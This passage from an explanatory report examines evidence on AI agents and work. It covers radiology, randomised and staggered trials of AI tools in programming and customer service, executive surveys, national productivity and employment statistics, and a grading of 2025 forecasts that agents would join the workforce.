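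These obstacles are unlikely to disappear suddenly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI did text-based tasks from their fields. The evaluations showed steady improvement across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This is evidence against forecasts that one new model will suddenly take over an occupation, although agents that work with software may develop differently from models that only write text.

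### The radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the best-known prediction of this kind in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would be better than radiologists at reading scans within five years, though he said it might take ten.

He had a good case on capability. Within a year, researchers had built a model that matched or beat radiologists at spotting pneumonia on a set of chest X-rays. By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, as Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine *Works in Progress*. The products flag possible strokes, measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and draft parts of reports. Most look for one condition or do one task, so a hospital needs many of them to cover even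 part of what a radiologist sees in a day.

Radiologists remained in demand. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology in 2025, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to *The New York Times*. Average pay reached about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Inflation accounts for most of that rise, but pay still grew faster than prices, which we wouldn't expect if AI were replacing radiologists.

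Radiology has most of the same obstacles as office work. Models often did worse at hospitals whose scans they had not trained on. Some insurers would not cover a diagnosis that no doctor had checked. In one study that Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors. By Amdahl's law, software that read every scan instantly and perfectly would make such a radiologist about 1.6 times as fast. Doctors were also ordering more scans, which used up at least some of the time saved.

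Radiology may be too reassuring a comparison for other office jobs. A general-purpose agent can switch between tasks, unlike a stroke detector, and few offices face rules as strict as a hospital's. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may turn out to be right, but American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so hospitals that stopped training them in 2016, as he advised, would have had no new ones from about 2021.

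## What happens to output when workers use AI

A firm does not necessarily produce more to sell when AI halves the time a task takes. Researchers have measured AI's effects on the time workers spend on one task, the number of tasks they finish, the products their teams release, and their firms' sales per employee. The gains tend to be smaller when the measure is closer to what the firm sells, so readers can infer little about output from a prediction based on time saved on tasks.

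The most trustworthy studies are randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets AI, so the keenest workers don't all end up in one group. Staggered rollouts are next best. Some workers get a tool months before others, and researchers compare the two groups in the meantime. Most studies of both kinds tested chat assistants or code completion, and only a few have tested agents.

### Time spent on one task

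From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR chose at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

METR (2026) published a follow-up in February that covered 57 developers, more than 800 tasks, and tools from August 2025 onwards. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. For the returning developers, the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

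METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% chose not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

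The effect of this selection can be large. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial measures a saving of 5%, but the saving across all ten is 27.5%. The bias also grows as AI improves, because more people refuse to work without it.

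The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date, but the follow-up doesn't provide a reliable figure to replace it. Some developers ran several agents at once and could no longer say how long any one task had taken.

Saving time is also of little use if the answer is wrong. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) describes an experiment with 758 consultants, who worked 25% faster with AI on tasks that suited it. On a task the researchers chose because AI handled it badly, consultants using AI were 19% less likely to get the right answer.

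### Work finished per worker

The best-known study of customer support followed 5,172 support staff as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. According to Frontier, staff resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant, and less experienced staff gained most. The number of issues resolved is close to a direct measure of a support department's output. But working faster doesn't increase the number of customers who need help, so the employer gains only if it needs fewer hours of support or uses the spare hours well. The assistant was also an early one, since the study first came out in April 2023.

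Programmers gained a similar amount from code completion, which suggests the next few lines as they type. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at three companies and found that those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 6% and 46%.

The broadest trial of office work covered 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 organisations and gave some of them an AI assistant built into their ordinary software. Over six months, people who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, or 5% of a 40-hour week, but the trial can't show whether they produced anything in the time they saved. The researchers found no wider change in the tasks people did. Frontier attributes this to giving the tool to individuals without changing how their organisations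 worked.

### Trials of agents

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has tested both an AI assistant and an AI agent with its customer service staff. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes the trial of the assistant, which suggested replies while a person decided what to send. Staff responded faster, and those with the lowest customer ratings beforehand improved most.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a randomised trial of an AI agent that chatted with customers itself, while a person supervised and could take over. The trial involved 647 workers over 17 days in August 2024. Chats became 3.2% shorter overall, with no clear change in customers' ratings or in how often they came back with the same problem. The agent could take only standard enquiries, which made up 5.8% of chats. Those chats became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings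 fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

Outcomes varied widely around the average. The agent finished 35% of its chats alone, and these were 65% shorter than similar chats handled by people. In another 44%, it met a problem beyond its abilities and a person took over. These chats ended up 19% longer than if a person had handled them from the start. When the monitoring software stepped in because the customer was already frustrated, the chat took 41% longer, and workers put less effort into resolving it.

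Chats that the agent took no part in became 1.8% shorter and got slightly better ratings, because supervisors switched away from them less often. This gain was small but applied to 94% of chats, so it accounts for well over half of the total time saved if both kinds of chat take about the same time. A study of only the agent's own chats would not have measured this saving. But chat length is an imperfect measure of labour, because these workers handled about three chats at once.

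Evidence on more recent agents comes mainly from programming and is not randomised. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents from January to April 2026. They counted merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes accepted into a project. Early adopters merged 24% more than the researchers expected based on the records of colleagues who used neither agent. The confidence interval runs from 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain did not clearly fade over the four months.

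Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% is what the new agents added. However, people who adopt a tool in its first week may differ from their colleagues in ways the comparison doesn't account for. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the agents.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The average developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, so the company met its target. But AI users gained only about 46% relative to colleagues who were not using AI in the same months. Two stricter methods estimated average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Those methods probably understate a gain that builds up with use, but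 the estimate still depends heavily on which comparison is used.

### From code to software that people use

A pull request is a proposed code change, not a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026, through three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

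| Measure | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

The developers produced 17 times as much code but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other. This is low, so extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time.

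A simple version of the model has one stage and gives code and human effort equal weight:

*Y* = 1/∛(1/(2*X*³) + 1/(2*H*³))

Here *Y* is output, *X* is the amount of code and *H* is human effort, and all three start at 1. The cubes follow from the elasticity of 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. Speeding up the reviewing would then raise output a great deal, even though a better code-writing agent would add nothing.

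The researchers found a moderate overall increase in new apps since mid-2025 on four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where faster programming could save money without producing a new app.

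### Sales, jobs and pay

Firms' own productivity figures should in principle capture all the downstream effects of workers using AI. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, conducted from November 2025 to January 2026, 89% of executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the past three years. The average reported effect was a gain of 0.29%. Since 69% of the firms used AI, at most about one in six of the firms using it reported any effect.

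The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.3%. They had predicted their own firms' sales and staff numbers quite well, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but they have no such record of predicting the effects of AI.

Executives in the four countries expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%. The employees were all American, so a fairer comparison is with American executives, who expected a cut of 1.2%. British executives who expected cuts said that about two thirds would come from hiring fewer people, which existing staff might not notice, and this may explain part of the gap. Allen adds that executives also expected larger productivity gains than employees did, and the pressure on executives to report using AI may play a part.

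In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US finance chiefs and similar executives near the end of 2025. Their answers implied that AI had raised revenue per worker by about 0.6% that year. The median small firm planned to spend only $357 per employee on AI in 2026, so a large effect would have been surprising.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish records instead of executives' opinions. Yotzov and colleagues report that the pair found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or employment up to 2024, for individual workers or whole workplaces. This is good evidence against large early effects on jobs and pay, but weaker evidence about output, because a firm can produce more without changing either. The data also predate today's agents.

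Investing in AI does seem to have made some firms more productive. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found this effect and attribute it to lasting, firm-specific knowledge that employees with AI skills build up as they work. A firm that only buys licences may not get the same result.

### Where the saved time goes

Workers take some of the time that AI saves as "dark leisure", such as a less hectic Friday, which benefits them but doesn't increase output.

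Checking takes up more of the saved time. At the company that doubled its pull requests, each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewing would have used up more of the saved time if people had kept checking as carefully as before.

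Less checking can lead to rework later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but time spent on reviews, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later undid. That is reassuring, but reversals are a crude measure of quality, and some faults take longer than a few months to appear.

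People also take on work that wasn't worth doing before. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but the project hardly needs it.

Suppose AI saves an analyst four hours in a 40-hour week. If the analyst spends one of those hours checking, one making unnecessary slides and one on a longer lunch, one hour is left for useful extra work. The 10% saving in time then raises output by only 2.5%. If the extra work waits in a manager's inbox, the firm doesn't benefit from it until the manager reads it.

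A firm can also benefit in ways that don't show up in a productivity measure. The wholesaler's accountant used her six spare hours a month to chase unpaid invoices. The company got its money sooner, but its sales and headcount stayed the same, so sales per employee, the measure Yotzov and colleagues used, would not have changed.

### Why trials may understate the gains

Studies take so long that the tools they test are usually out of date by publication. The paper on Alibaba's agent came out in May 2026, 21 months after the trial, and METR notes that most of the relevant experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

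It is unclear whether better models lead to larger gains at work. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools grew with each generation and followed the release of major models. In a study of one company, He and colleagues found that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of three major releases. But only 36 developers there were still working without AI after the last release, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

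Trials are also short. A 17-day trial mostly captures people's first attempts at supervising an agent. The company with the doubling target took ten months to reach it. Most of the estimated gain came from developers' accumulated use of AI, and a smaller part came when they first adopted it.

A trial that gives an AI tool to randomly chosen individuals leaves the organisation around them unchanged, so their colleagues still expect the same meetings and approvals. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that even firms with company-wide ChatGPT accounts are still learning how to fit AI into their workflows. In a McKinsey survey that Frontier cites, 55% of respondents at the companies getting the most from AI said they had fundamentally redesigned their work, compared with 20% elsewhere. Successful companies may be better at reorganising anyway, so the survey doesn't prove that redesign caused the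 gains.

Randomising whole teams or departments would test this better. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a Harvard Business School experiment registered for February 2026, is a step in that direction. It compares agents that use local knowledge with a centrally developed agent and a standard assistant.

This evidence does not show how large the understatement is. A forecast about 2027 could reasonably allow for larger gains on tasks than the published trials found, but the assumption that the whole increase will reach a firm's sales would be much harder to defend.

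### Reported and measured gains

The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up, but it had slowed them down. On average, they overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. One likely reason is that watching an agent work feels easier than doing the work, even if it takes longer.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times.

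Both answers can be honest. A researcher might, say, now do in 40 hours what would have taken 120 by hand, which is three times as fast. Of the 120 hours, 40 are work the researcher would have done anyway. The other 80 are extras, such as the dashboard, and are worth a quarter as much per hour. The total value is 40 + 80/4, or 60, which is 1.5 times the original 40.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR was able to review public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, gave lower estimates than any other group. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

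Executives show a similar pattern. The chief financial officers surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues thought AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones, but their answers on revenue and headcount implied a gain of only 0.6%. The researchers suggest that revenue may take time to catch up, or may not yet reflect better quality. Overestimation by the executives would explain the gap equally well, and only later revenue figures can show which explanation is right.

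### Questions to ask of a productivity figure

Predictions about agents often come with a claim such as "AI has doubled our engineers' output". The company that He and colleagues studied could truthfully have made this claim, so it is a useful test case.

1. **What does the figure count?** Here it counts pull requests, which leaves out design, meetings and training junior staff. Some figures don't measure productivity at all. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, according to *Vibe Coding*. That is a measure of how intensively Google uses AI.
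2. **What is the comparison?** The doubling compares developers with their own output a year earlier. Part of the rise happened across the whole company, and may have had other causes.
3. **Whose gain is it?** The heaviest users roughly tripled their output within nine months of adopting AI, while light users gained nothing. Adopting AI raised output by 44% on newer projects and by about 12% on those begun before 2022, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero.
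4. **Did people work more?** Developers were active on one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain.
5. **What did it cost?** Spending on the main coding agent rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The agent's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.
6. **Who measured it, and with which tools?** The researchers used the company's records, and none of them worked there. The data stop in April 2026, so they leave out the models released since.
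7. **Does the work resemble the work in the prediction?** This company sells software, gave its developers unlimited AI and encouraged them to experiment. A forecaster who wants to apply its results to a payroll department needs evidence that payroll can change as quickly, and so far nearly all the evidence on recent agents comes from programmers.

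## Looking for the effect in national productivity and employment figures

A real change in how people work can be too small to see in a year of national statistics. Anyone checking a prediction about agents against official figures should first estimate how large a change in those figures the prediction implies.

### From hours to national output

The rise in output per hour across an economy is roughly the increase in the share of hours that AI affects, multiplied by the gain in those hours:

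rise in output per hour ≈ Δ*s* × *g*

Suppose the share of work hours in which Americans use generative AI grows by 1.6 percentage points in a year, and workers produce a third more in each hour they use it than they would without it. Then national output per hour rises by 0.016 × 1/3, or about 0.5%.

Both inputs are generous. The share grew by about 1.5 points a year from late 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, but it dropped in August, which lowers the average since late 2024 to about 0.7 points a year. A gain of a third is also larger than the gains found in trials, which were 15% for customer support staff and 26% for programmers. If the share grew by 0.7 points and the gain were 15%, output per hour would rise by 0.1%.

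The 0.5% is a rise in the level of output per hour. Growth would get another half point the following year only if the share of hours rose by another 1.6 points. If the share stopped rising, the economy would keep the extra output, but growth would return to its old rate.

The calculation rests on several assumptions. The table changes one at a time, for a share that goes from 4.7% to 6.3%.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Rise in output per hour |
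|---|---|---|
| All of the above hold | | 0.5% |
| All the extra output is useful | Half of it is slides nobody needed | 0.3% |
| Other people's hours stay the same | Every ten new hours with AI cost a colleague one hour of reviewing | 0.4% |
| An hour with AI is worth the same as any other | AI users are better paid, and their hours are worth 1.5 times the average | 0.8% |
| The gain per hour is constant | Better models raise it from a third to a half, including for people who already used AI | 1.6% |

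The last row matters most for a forecast about 2027, because it means that better models could triple the effect even if people spent no more time using AI. The estimate also assumes, though the table doesn't list it, that AI adds to output only while people are using it. The survey measures those hours, so an agent that reconciles ledgers overnight adds to output without adding to the hours measured.

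Baslandze and colleagues surveyed finance chiefs, whose answers implied a gain of about 0.6% in revenue per worker for 2025. That is close to 0.5%, but two rough estimates can easily agree by chance.

### The official figures

US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which reports the official release of 5 November. Output grew by 3.7% and hours worked by 0.1%. The figures cover the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government and many nonprofit organisations.

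An annual rate is what a year's growth would be if the quarter's pace continued. The third quarter's annual rate of 3.6% corresponds to an actual rise of about 0.9% from the second quarter. Productivity grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, the headline figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The second quarter's annual rate was also 2.1%, so the rates for the two quarters before it must have averaged about 1.4%. Someone could argue for or against an AI boom by quoting only the 3.6% or only the 1.4%.

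The 3.6% is a preliminary estimate, and the Bureau's revisions can be large. In September, its second-quarter figure was still 1.4%, according to Newsroom America. The Bureau raised it to 2.1% in November because output had grown faster than it first thought. An AI effect of 0.5% spread evenly over a year would add half a point to each quarter's annual rate, less than that 0.7-point revision.

The past year's productivity growth of 2.1% was about 0.6 points faster than the 1.5% annual average from 2007 to 2019. That difference is roughly the effect expected from AI, based on the multiplication above. But growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, and compared with that period, the past year has no extra growth to attribute to AI. AI also cannot be the whole reason for the faster growth since 2019, because that period includes three years before ChatGPT existed.

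Weak hiring is one rival explanation for rising productivity. Productivity rises when spending stays strong and employers add few hours. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics says that hiring has been relatively weak this year and that growth in total hours is slowing. A hiring slowdown can also raise average productivity by changing who is at work. If nine experienced employees each produce 100 units an hour and a trainee produces 40, the average is 94. If the trainee leaves and the firm doesn't hire a replacement, the average rises to 100, though nobody works any better. But weak hiring can also slow productivity growth. Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo told Marketplace that productivity might be growing faster if more people were moving to jobs that suited them.

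Investment can also raise productivity, because workers with better equipment produce more per hour, whether or not the equipment involves AI. Building a data centre counts towards national output straight away, apart from the imported parts, so the AI boom can raise output before AI saves office workers any time.

Pay figures are also inconclusive. After inflation, hourly pay rose only 1.0% over the year, and labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Both are consistent with AI replacing workers, but labour's share had been falling slowly for years before generative AI.

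### How large an effect would have to be

Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to AI, annual productivity growth varies around its long-run trend with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. An AI effect would then need to be about two points to stand out in a single year. If workers produce a third more in each hour they use AI, the share of work hours in which they use it would have to rise by six points, from 5.3% to more than 11%.

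A smaller effect takes longer to detect. Averaging over *n* years divides the noise by the square root of *n*, so an extra half point of growth a year would be detectable after 16 years. The wait would be shorter if bad years tend to precede good ones, but uncertainty about the underlying trend makes it longer. One year of national data is therefore almost no help in judging whether AI is adding 0.5% to productivity or nothing.

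National productivity figures can still rule out the boldest claims. Suppose office work at a computer takes up a third of American work hours. Under the strict reading of Mustafa Suleyman's February prediction, AI would fully automate more than half of that work by August 2027. If firms cut the freed hours or put them to equally good use, the same output would need about a sixth fewer hours, and output per hour would rise by 20%. Noise and revisions couldn't hide a rise that large. If productivity grows by only 2% or 3% in the year to August 2027, either the automation hasn't happened or workers have spent nearly all of the freed hours on less productive work.

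### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had been buying computers for years, yet American productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s, at around 1.5% a year. Economists called this the Solow paradox, and Paul David tried to explain it with the history of the electric motor. Productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s to nearly 3% a year and stayed high for about a decade.

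Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave a more precise explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A technology such as the computer or AI is of little use until firms train people, reorganise work and develop new products around it. These are investments, since their benefits come later, but national accounts mostly leave them out. Statisticians record the hours people spend on them but not what those hours produce.

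Suppose a firm has 100 employees who together make 100 units a day. For a year, ten of them write instructions for agents, tidy the company's files and redesign its approvals, while the other 90 make 90 units a day. Measured output per hour falls by 10%, although the firm has also developed a better way of working. When the ten return to their usual jobs, the 100 employees make 115 units a day. Measured productivity rises by 28% from its low point, but the real improvement on the original 100 units is 15%. On a graph, the fall and later rise look like a J.

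The official figures are therefore too low at first and too high later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the idea to computer hardware and software and estimated that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) was 15.9% higher than the official measure by the end of 2017.

Such a dip could easily hide the gains from AI for now. If American workers spent an extra 1% of their hours preparing for agents, measured productivity would be about 1% lower, a loss twice as large as the gain in the first calculation. The wholesaler's accountant was doing similar preparation when she spent months rechecking every line. The later saving depended on her growing confidence in the agent, but nobody would have recorded that confidence as an investment.

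### When "it will show up later" can be tested

Forecasters can reasonably cite the J-curve to say that the benefits are coming. But both weak and strong productivity fit the theory, so a forecaster who can cite either as support has made no prediction.

To be testable, the claim needs a size and a date. The American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues around the turn of 2026 gave both when they expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 2.3% over three years. Researchers can check this by surveying the same firms in early 2029. A forecaster who relies on the J-curve should also name something that ought to be visible already, since under that theory firms invest heavily during the dip. For example, firms that are reorganising around agents should be spending a lot of time on training and redesign, and should for a while look less productive than similar firms that are not.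 If surveys found that few firms were doing this, low productivity would mean that AI had not yet done much.

Saying that the effect will come later makes a prediction impossible to disprove if no date is given, or if the date is pushed back a year every year. A forecast with a deadline is also wrong if the effect comes after the deadline. If someone predicted in January 2025 that agents would materially change companies' output that year, a surge in 2029 would not make the forecast true.

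The computer is also an unusually favorable precedent. People remember Solow's remark because productivity growth did eventually speed up, and they tend to forget technologies that were supposed to raise productivity and never did.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employment figures can show effects that productivity figures don't, because researchers can compare groups of workers in the same economy. The best-known attempt, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

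The data showed no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Workers over 25 had no comparable gap.

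The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost a job. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, and separations fell. The gap is also small relative to the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed groups, so the missing jobs amount to at most about 1.2% of the sample's employment, spread over three and a half years.

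The Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet disputed the explanation in *Looking for the Ladder*. They pointed out that almost half of the fall for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when ChatGPT was about seven months old and OpenAI had not yet released its version for large companies. Job advertisements in exposed occupations had peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates.

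They also noticed that when workers are sorted into narrow age groups, a general hiring freeze can look like a problem that affects only the young. If an occupation stops hiring for a year and dismisses nobody, its 22-year-olds turn 23 and no new ones arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Anyone can check this arithmetic, which matters because Google sells AI and might prefer a reassuring answer.

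The Stanford researchers replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which found that the occupations most exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. The researchers conceded part of the point about timing. Once they allowed for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they accepted that other factors probably explained at least some of the earlier fall.

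Later data have strengthened the case in one way, because the gap was 15% in July 2025 and kept widening for almost another year, long after interest rates had peaked. The gap is also largest where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to automate tasks, which the interest-rate explanation doesn't predict. As for the quirk about age, the researchers found a similar pattern among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people enter exposed and less exposed jobs in more similar ways.

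Critics can also cite a new result in the August revision: adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 points to 9. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* reports that recent graduates, who used to have lower unemployment than other workers, are now about a third more likely to be unemployed. Alternatively, AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

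A more worrying problem is that a large government survey does not match the ADP records. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. According to *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the revision, the discrepancy is mainly in education, health care and public administration, and is partly due to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

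Other government records are closer to the ADP result. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries and states fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Tucker also found some signs that the trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

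The strongest evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern among young workers there, but it was unrelated to whether their firm encouraged AI use, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). If AI were replacing young staff, the firms that encouraged AI use most should have cut back most. In the United States, however, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that such comparisons are hard to interpret, partly because firms that choose to adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways.

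Studies of the whole workforce find little effect from AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, calculated that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 among the least exposed. The Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations had been broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as its researchers report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Both results are compatible with a gap among young workers. The household survey behind much of this work is too small to give reliable figures for narrow age groups, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Unemployment by occupation is also based on people's last job, so it leaves out graduates who have never had one. These graduates may be the most important group here, since the San Francisco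 Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* traces the drop mainly to fewer people moving into jobs straight from outside the workforce.

AI most likely accounts for some of the gap that has opened since 2024 and for little of what came before. That would not prove that agents are doing the missing workers' jobs, because payroll records look the same whether an employer leaves a junior post empty because an agent already does the work or because of a confident forecast about AI.

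## Grading the prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025

The best-known forecast about AI agents covered 2025, so it can now be graded. In *Reflections*, a blog post from early January 2025, Altman wrote of 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and see them "materially change the output of companies". He did not define his terms, set a threshold or give a probability.

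### Other promises from that winter

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was more concrete. At Davos on 21 January he said that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you" (Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says*, 2025). His examples were filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and he said, "We're going to be able to do that, no question." In March he made a checkable forecast that AI could beat human programmers on competitive coding benchmarks by the end of the year (Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil*).

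Other executives made claims that are harder to grade. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, said that today's chief executives would be the last to "manage a workforce of only human beings" (Axios, *Fierce debate at Davos over AI's business value*, 2025). Nobody can grade that claim until today's chief executives have retired. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia called agents "the new digital workforce" but gave no date (Fortune, 2025). Dario Amodei did name the year, telling the *Financial Times* that in 2025 AI would be able to do what a PhD student or an early-career professional does (quoted in Marcus, *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*).

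### What appeared in 2025

OpenAI started with a modest feature in January 2025, when it added Tasks to ChatGPT to schedule reminders and summaries. On 23 January it released Operator, an agent that clicked and typed in a web browser. Axios (2025) said Operator offered only "slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order grocery deliveries".

Agents remained unreliable at web errands all year. Newport describes ChatGPT Agent, a later OpenAI product, spending 14 minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Weil had said agents would, "no question", fill out forms, which often involves using drop-down menus.

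Agents did much better at coding. Anthropic released Claude Code in February, and by May both OpenAI and Google had coding agents of their own. These systems write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. In his review of the year, *2025*, the programmer Simon Willison says Claude Code was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by early December (Willison, 2025). The best models' 50% time horizon on software tasks rose from under 30 minutes in 2024 to nearly five hours by the end of 2025. Willison counts search as the other success because agents could now gather material for 15 minutes and produce a usable report.

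Even in coding, much of the improvement came late in the year. METR's trial in the first half of the year found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In October Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, still called coding agents "net unhelpful" for one of his projects. They were good at code that resembled what was already on the internet, but the code for his project didn't.

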